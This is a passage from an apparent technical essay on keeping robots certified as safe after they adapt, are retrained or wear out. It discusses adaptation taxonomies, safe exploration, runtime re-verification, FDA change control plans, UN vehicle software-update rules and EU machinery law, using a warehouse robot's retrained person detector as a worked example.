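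A more damaging problem is that perception has no layer of its own, although every layer depends on it. Suppose the taxi in the Cruise crash had been given the sensible principle of never moving after a collision until everyone's position is known. A model checker could have proved that the taxi's agent complied, but the taxi might still have pulled over, because its software had classified the crash as a side impact and lost track of the pedestrian, and so might have registered nobody as missing. The principle would have helped only if it required the taxi to stay still when people's positions were uncertain, and if the system could detect that uncertainty.

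Someone also has to decide when the principles take over from the rules. If the threshold is low, the car will often cross solid lines without good reason, and if it is high, the car will wait behind a broken-down lorry for hours. Recognising an abnormal situation is a hard perception problem, and a false alarm would allow the car to break the law.

People disagree about the principles as well. Fisher and colleagues suggest ranking outcomes, so that a falling drone would hit a pile of rubbish rather than the parked car beside it. Hardly anyone would object to that ranking, but they also mention that German law, when they wrote, did not let a driver exceed the speed limit even to save a life, because speeding endangers others. Another country might decide differently, and the same car would then need different principles on each side of the border. A regulator with democratic authority should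 probably choose the principles, but few regulators have tried to write them down precisely enough for software.

Many newer systems have no separate layers to inspect. A network that turns camera images directly into steering commands may follow traffic rules, but it contains no list of them. Developers could put a small rational agent above the network to approve or reject its commands, but the agent, like other monitors, would often need its own learned perception.

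These objections are serious for the claim that the framework could certify a whole system, but less so for its licensing exercise. A team working on any robot, with or without a principles layer, can list what a human driver, pilot or picker is assumed to know and turn each item into a test. For the warehouse, the list might begin with the fact that people run when a fire alarm sounds.

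## Robots that change after approval

An approval describes a robot as it was when the assessors examined it. Suppose the warehouse robot passed its stopping tests in March. By June, its maker has retrained the person detector, and the robot has adjusted its grip and routes from three months of work. A critic could argue as follows:

1. The certificate covers a fixed configuration, meaning particular hardware, software and settings.
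2. The developers gathered their evidence on that configuration.
3. The robot no longer has that configuration.
4. The certificate and the evidence therefore no longer show that the robot is safe.

Regulators usually approve a fixed configuration. *AEGIS*, a paper on governing medical AI, notes that makers generally lock learning devices after authorisation. But this is a regulatory choice. A certificate can also cover a range of configurations. A car, for example, stays approved when its brake pads wear by a millimetre.

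Test results apply only to the configuration that was tested, but a proof covers every configuration that satisfies its assumptions. Much of the evidence also concerns parts that stayed the same. For example, the results of brake tests still hold after the detector is retrained.

Every robot's configuration changes after approval, because parts wear even when the software is frozen. The robot's surroundings change too. In *Safety-Critical Adaptation in Self-Adaptive Systems*, Diemert and Weber (2022) imagine a city that paints the edges of some pavements red, which leaves a delivery robot unable to detect them. The evidence about the robot's edge detection is then out of date, even though nobody has modified the robot.

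After a robot changes, somebody has to explain why each piece of evidence still applies. The critic's conclusion that any change invalidates all the evidence is too strong, because no machine could then keep its certificate for long.

### Four types of adaptation

Diemert and Weber divide a self-adaptive system into a managed part, which does the work, and a managing part, which changes the managed part's settings. They call an adaptation safe if neither any available setting nor the switch between settings leads to a hazard. For example, two arm controllers might each be safe, but switching between them mid-lift might drop the load. They also sort adaptations by their effect on the safety case.

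| Type | Affects safety? | What developers know in advance | Safety case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No | The adaptation can't interfere with safety functions | Fixed |
| I | Yes | Every available setting is safe throughout the operational design domain | Fixed |
| II | Yes | Every available setting is safe under extra conditions | The system adds the conditions, with evidence that they hold |
| III | Yes | Nobody has listed the available settings | The system assesses each new setting, adds the results and tracks safety indicators |

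Diemert and Weber illustrate the types with a water heater that becomes dangerous if its outflow exceeds 90 °C for more than two seconds. In the type I version, the heater picks from ten controller settings that engineers have already shown to be safe. In the type II version, it may pick an aggressive setting once it has confirmed through long observation that the incoming water is flowing fast and is below 2 °C. In the type III version, it generates new neural networks and installs those that pass a set of simulations. If the water then spends more than a minute of any hour within 5% of the limit, the heater resets its controller.

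Whether a program learns does not determine its type. One that learns which of ten proven settings works best is still type I, and Diemert and Weber conclude that such learning can't affect safety. That conclusion needs qualifying, because rapid switching between two controllers can make a machine unstable even if each is stable on its own. The designers of a humanoid, for instance, might therefore also need to set a minimum time between switches.

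The five changes below show how the types apply to the warehouse robot.

| Change | Example | Type |
|---|---|---|
| Tuning within proven bounds | The robot varies its acceleration between 0.5 and 1 m/s² to suit the load | I |
| Reconfiguration after a fault | The scanner fails, and the robot continues at half speed with a backup camera that needs 300 lux | II |
| Software update retrained on fleet data | The maker installs new weights for the person detector | 0 if a separate scanner stops the robot, otherwise closest to III |
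| Learning on the robot itself | The robot changes its grip after each dropped part | III |
| New task by instruction | A worker asks the foundation model for something to clean a bench with | None |

Switching to the backup camera is a type II adaptation because it raises the robot's minimum light level from the original 100 lux to 300 lux. Diemert and Weber's rules let a type II adaptation add constraints but never remove them, so the robot can't lift the 300-lux limit by itself after someone replaces the scanner. A technician has to restore the original configuration. Requiring a technician is sensible after a repair, but it would be awkward for a robot that adapts to the seasons.

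The software update fits the taxonomy only loosely, because the maker's engineers, not the robot, decide on the change. They have more time to test it than a robot would, and they can refuse to release it.

If a robot is given a new task but its model weights, code and settings are still those that the assessors examined, it still has its certified configuration. Yet nobody may have tested it on that task. Someone therefore has to compare the robot's present use with the use that the evidence covers, as well as comparing configurations.

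Medical regulators have the same problem with generative AI, which FDA (2026) addressed in an August discussion paper. According to Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026), open-ended requests make it hard to confine such a device to its intended use. The agency is considering evaluating these devices much as hospitals check doctors' credentials. It may also accept more uncertainty before sale in return for more monitoring afterwards. Monitoring could reveal that the warehouse robot often fetches the wrong box, but fetching the wrong solvent even once could injure someone before anybody reviewed the records.

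### Keeping changes within proven bounds

The strongest answer to the critic is to limit the change so that the earlier proof still applies. The proof about fixed obstacles covers any acceleration up to a stated maximum. If that maximum is 1 m/s², the warehouse robot may learn any lower acceleration without a new proof.

If the robot learned to accelerate at 1.5 m/s² while its software still used the old value, it could start to accelerate 1.05 m from a rack and hit the rack at 0.6 m/s. The developers could substitute the new value into the same formula, which would increase the required distance from 1.04 m to 1.14 m. A short program outside the learning component has to enforce whichever limit they choose.

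Setting a range of allowed values works for a few physical quantities with a known effect on safety. It doesn't work for a neural network that detects people in camera images, because nobody can state a range for its millions of weights within which it still detects them. Engineers can limit how the robot responds to the network's output, but that doesn't keep earlier evidence about how often the network misses people valid after its weights change.

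### Safe exploration

A robot that uses reinforcement learning on real hardware may injure someone on its first bad attempt. Shields and barrier functions block actions that engineers already know to be dangerous, while safe exploration methods deal with actions whose effects are still unknown.

One such method, SafeOpt, starts from a setting that engineers know to be safe and works outwards. It fits a Gaussian process to the results so far. This is a statistical model that gives an estimate and a margin of error for every untried setting, and the margin grows with distance from the settings already tried. The robot may try a new setting only if the worst value within the margin still meets the safety limit.

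Suppose the designers want the warehouse robot to brake as gently as possible, to reduce jolts to its load, while still stopping within 1.0 m. A simplified version of the method replaces the statistical model with a fixed assumption that each 0.1 m/s² reduction in deceleration adds at most 5 cm to the stopping distance. Measurements are accurate to 2 cm.

| Braking tried | Measured stopping distance | Pessimistic value | Gentlest braking allowed next |
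|---|---|---|---|
| 2.00 m/s² | 0.86 m | 0.88 m | 1.76 m/s² |
| 1.76 m/s² | 0.94 m | 0.96 m | 1.68 m/s² |
| 1.68 m/s² | 0.97 m | 0.99 m | 1.66 m/s² |

The search ends at 1.66 m/s², where the remaining margin is no larger than the measurement error. The true limit is about 1.61 m/s², so the robot gets close to it without crossing it.

SafeOpt guarantees that, with a high probability chosen by the designers, no trial violates the limit. This requires a safe starting point, results that vary as smoothly as the model assumes, measurement errors of the expected size, and conditions that stay the same between trials. For example, if somebody spills oil on the floor after the second trial, the third could take the robot well past 1.0 m.

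Berkenkamp, Schoellig and Krause tested the method on a real four-rotor drone in *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes* (2016). The drone started with a poor but safe controller and tuned it in flight without human intervention. "Safe" meant that flight performance stayed above a threshold, which is a much narrower claim than saying nobody could get hurt. The number of trials needed grows quickly with the number of settings, so the method suits a controller with a few settings, not a large network.

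A high probability of safety in each tuning session may still be too low for a fleet. If 1,000 robots retuned themselves every month with a 99% guarantee per session, up to 120 sessions a year, on average, could include a violation. The designers would still need a separate protective stop.

### Re-verification during operation

A robot can also check each change before it takes effect. Self-adaptive robots often run a loop that monitors the situation, analyses it, plans a change and executes it. *Software Engineering for Self-Adaptive Robotics* (2025), a research agenda, describes an extra step before execution, called "Legitimate", in which software verifies and validates the plan's safety.

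*Formal Evidence Generation for Assurance Cases for Robotic Software Models* (2026) suggests that a robot could update its safety case as it checks each change. The paper's tools translate requirements written in templates into formal properties, check them against a model of the robot's software and turn the results into evidence. The robot would reject a change that failed the check and store the new evidence for one that passed. The paper applies the tools to several robots but only proposes using them during operation.

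Diemert and Weber describe two earlier systems that updated or evaluated such cases during operation. ENTRUST begins with a partly completed case and fills in the rest as the system runs. Its developers demonstrated it on an underwater vehicle and a stock-trading platform, and focused more on reliability and performance than on safety. AC-ROS attaches measurements to the lowest claims of a case. If the measurements show that the case no longer holds, the robot switches to another mode from a list prepared in advance. Its developers used a small four-wheeled research vehicle.

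The time available for checking depends on the robot. If a model checker takes ten minutes, the warehouse robot could wait at its charger, but a drone with a damaged rotor could not wait. Automatic checks also cover only the properties that someone has specified, so they might reject a new route that brings the robot too close to people but accept a new grip that drops sharp parts, if no property covers the grip.

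### Dynamic self-certification

Re-verification deals with changes that the robot plans, but unplanned changes such as faults and wear can also take it outside its certified limits. In *Verifiable Self-Certifying Autonomous Systems* (2018), Fisher, Collins and colleagues proposed a way for a robot to detect when this has happened. The robot assesses whether its existing certificate still applies and acts to stop the problem getting worse. They call this self-certification, which is a confusing name because the robot doesn't issue itself a new certificate.

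The robot needs four models for this. A safety model contains the limits and assumptions from the safety case, and a self model describes each component and its expected behaviour. A task model lists the jobs, and an interaction model covers what the robot must communicate to people. A rational agent, the kind of decision program with explicit rules described earlier, uses all four to decide whether the robot should continue.

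In their example, a drone must send its flight status to the ground every second. In the drone's self model, the antenna works if and only if the drone can both send and receive. When the antenna is damaged, a monitor infers that the drone can't send and has therefore violated the requirement. This doesn't quite follow from the formula, because a damaged antenna might still send but no longer receive. Fisher and colleagues allow for that at the next stage, where the agent finds out which function has failed. If the drone can still send, it may continue. Otherwise the agent looks for another way to communicate and, if there is none, lands.

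The warehouse robot could measure its braking at every stop. If its deceleration fell from 2 to 1.8 m/s², the robot could call a technician and meanwhile limit its speed to 1.39 m/s, which would keep the required separation at 2.38 m. The safety case would have to permit that response.

Fisher and colleagues reported no experiments. They expected engineers to write the first monitors by hand, because extracting limits automatically from long, informal safety cases would be extremely complex. More fundamentally, the robot can detect only departures it can measure. It can detect that a sensor is sending 10 updates a second when its self model specifies 20, but a sensor that sends wrong data on time is harder to detect. It is also harder to detect that a person detector has become worse at recognising crouching workers, because the robot has no record of the people it missed.

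### Approving changes in advance

Regulators can also approve a change before anyone makes it. Since December 2022, US law has let the maker of a medical device include a predetermined change control plan in its application. If the FDA authorises the plan, the maker can carry out the listed changes without a new application each time. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) specifies three parts, which the latest edition, FDA (2025), retains:

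- a description of the planned modifications
- a protocol for developing, testing and releasing them, with acceptance criteria set in advance
- an assessment of their benefits and risks.

The 2024 edition covers changes that engineers make and changes that software makes automatically. However, *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring* cautions that a plan is not a blanket permission for autonomous learning, new intended uses or unrestricted replacement of the model. A surgical robot's maker might use a plan to retrain an instrument tracker on more images, but not to let the robot start cutting tissue by itself.

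The law also limits the gradual decline that can occur when each device needs to match only its predecessor. Anyone comparing a new device with one that has such a plan must use the version from before the plan's changes, so small losses under the plan don't lower the standard for the new device.

Fibresolve, software that helps diagnose a lung disease, is a real example. According to *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System*, its updated version had to meet the same targets for overall accuracy as the original. The developers kept each patient's data within a single data set and checked that performance did not fall by more than an allowed margin in any subgroup.

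Few makers use these plans, although the counts differ. *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that researchers found plans for 43 of 794 AI devices authorised from 2023 to 2025, or 5.4%. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* gives 28 of 168 for 2024 alone, or 16.7%. *Evaluating Transparency of Predetermined Change Control Plans in FDA-Cleared Radiology AI Devices* counts 22 radiology devices with plans cleared in 2025. The 2024 and 2025 counts total 50, more than the 43 reported for all three years, so the studies can't all have counted the same thing correctly. Inconsistent public records may partly explain the difference, since the radiology review had to resolve conflicts between the FDA's database and its summaries for 9 of 34 devices.

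The same review found that the public summaries described no continuous monitoring of performance and gave no thresholds for retraining. The full plans may contain both, but outsiders can't check. This matters because, as *AEGIS* points out, a gradual loss of accuracy is not in itself an event that makers must report to the FDA.

### Software updates for road vehicles

UN Regulation No. 156, in force since January 2021, covers software updates to vehicles that need type approval. A manufacturer must have a software update management system, which an authority audits before issuing a certificate valid for up to three years. For each update, the manufacturer must identify the target vehicles, confirm that the software is compatible with them, and record whether it affects any approved system or any other system needed for safe driving.

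If a software update affects an approved vehicle system, the maker must ask the approval authority whether it needs an extension of the approval or a new one. An identification number in the vehicle links the software to its approval, so an inspector can check whether they match. The maker must also tell the user what the update is for and what it changes. If an over-the-air update fails, the vehicle must return to the previous version or enter a safe state.

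These rules ensure that someone checks whether an update matters, and they make it harder to change an approved car unnoticed. They don't specify how to check this for a retrained network. A carmaker that tested only the average miss rate could follow the whole procedure and still overlook that the network now misses one group of pedestrians more often.

### Substantial modification of machinery

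The European Union's Machinery Regulation has a narrower trigger. A substantial modification is a physical or digital change, made after a machine goes on sale or into service, that meets all these conditions:

- The manufacturer did not foresee or plan it.
- It affects safety by creating a new hazard or increasing an existing risk.
- It makes new protection necessary, either guards or protective devices that require a change to the safety control system, or measures to keep the machine stable or strong enough.

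Whoever makes such a modification takes on the manufacturer's duties and has to reassess the machine's conformity. For example, if a warehouse owner doubled the robot's top speed, the robot would need a longer scanner range and new stopping limits, and the owner would probably legally become its manufacturer.

The word "foreseen" is harder to apply to learned components. A maker might write in the technical file that it will retrain the detector twice a year. It has foreseen the retraining, but not that the detector will miss more crouching workers. If foreseeing the retraining is enough, that one sentence in the file could exempt every later version. The maker would still have its other duties, including correcting a machine that turns out to be dangerous.

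The EU's AI Act has a similar exception for high-risk AI, such as the AI in many medical devices. Providers don't need a new conformity assessment for changes they defined and documented during the original one. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* notes that the Act doesn't specify how detailed the definition must be. The American plans are stricter in this respect, because the FDA reviews the tests and acceptance criteria before it authorises the changes. For most robots under EU machinery law, no outsider reviews the maker's claim to have foreseen a change.

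### A retrained person detector

Suppose the maker retrains the warehouse robot's person detector on a year of fleet data and compares the old and new versions on the same 10,000 images.

| Posture | Images | Missed before | Missed after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standing | 9,000 | 9 | 1 |
| Crouching | 900 | 9 | 18 |
| Lying down | 100 | 10 | 5 |
| All | 10,000 | 28 | 24 |

The update lowers the detector's average miss rate from 0.28% to 0.24% but doubles the rate for crouching workers to 2%. It could still increase the number of people the robot hits. If a missed standing worker steps aside nine times in ten and other missed workers can't, expected collisions per 10,000 encounters rise from 19.9 to 23.1.

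The increase for crouching workers might be due to chance, depending on how much the two versions' errors overlap. If the new detector misses the same nine workers as the old one plus nine others, a difference that large would arise by chance only about 0.4% of the time. If the two versions miss entirely different workers, the figure is about 12%. Even then, the maker should have to show before releasing the update that it is not appreciably worse for any group, as with Fibresolve, rather than rely on a lack of proof that it is worse.

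If the protective stop relies on the detector, the evidence for the robot divides as follows.

| Evidence | After retraining |
|---|---|
| Brake tests and the failure rates of the controller and brakes | Still valid |
| Proof about stopping distances | Still true, but it depends on the detector finding the person |
| Worst-case reaction time of 0.2 s | Valid if the new network runs as fast on the same computer; the maker should measure this |
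| Miss rates for every posture, distance and kind of light | Repeat with images that played no part in training or in choosing between versions |
| Formal proofs about the network, and the alarm for unfamiliar images | Repeat, because both depend on the weights |
| Fleet record of detections | Describes the old version |
| Claim in the safety case that the robot detects people | Reopen, with the result for crouching workers as a defeater |

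If a separate laser scanner stops the robot, much less needs repeating because the evidence for the scanner remains valid. The change is type 0 as long as the new detector can't interfere with the scanner. The maker should still check whether the protective stop now triggers more often near crouching workers.

The simplest response is to keep the old version while collecting more images of crouching workers. Another is to run both versions and stop the robot if either detects a person. On these images, the pair would miss at most 1 standing, 9 crouching and 5 lying workers, or 15 in all. The robot would also stop for false alarms from either version, and the extra computing might delay its reaction. Each 0.1 seconds of delay would add 0.31 m to the protective distance.

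Who must be told about the update depends on the kind of machine. The table compares three products that use the same detector.

| Product | Effect of the update | Who has to be told |
|---|---|---|
| Medical robot with an FDA-authorised plan | The plan covers the update only if it meets the acceptance criteria | Users, as the plan provides; the FDA, through a new application, if the maker wants to release a version that fails |
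| Car under UN Regulation No. 156 | The maker checks whether it affects an approved system | The vehicle's user, and the approval authority if it does |
| Warehouse robot under EU machinery law | It is a substantial modification only if it meets all the conditions | A notified body that examined the detector's design, and national authorities if robots already in use present a risk |

Whether a notified body examined the warehouse robot's detector depends partly on what "self-evolving" means, which is unresolved. If no notified body examined it, and the retraining was planned, the maker could release the new version without asking anyone outside the company.

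The plan for the medical robot would prevent the release only if it set a limit for each group, because the new version would meet a limit on the average. If the new version were released, users might learn of the change from a revised label, the method in 70% of the notification plans that Eglovitch describes. The warehouse robot's maker has to warn the owner about remaining hazards, but workers who restock the lowest shelves would probably hear about the higher miss rate only if their employer told them.
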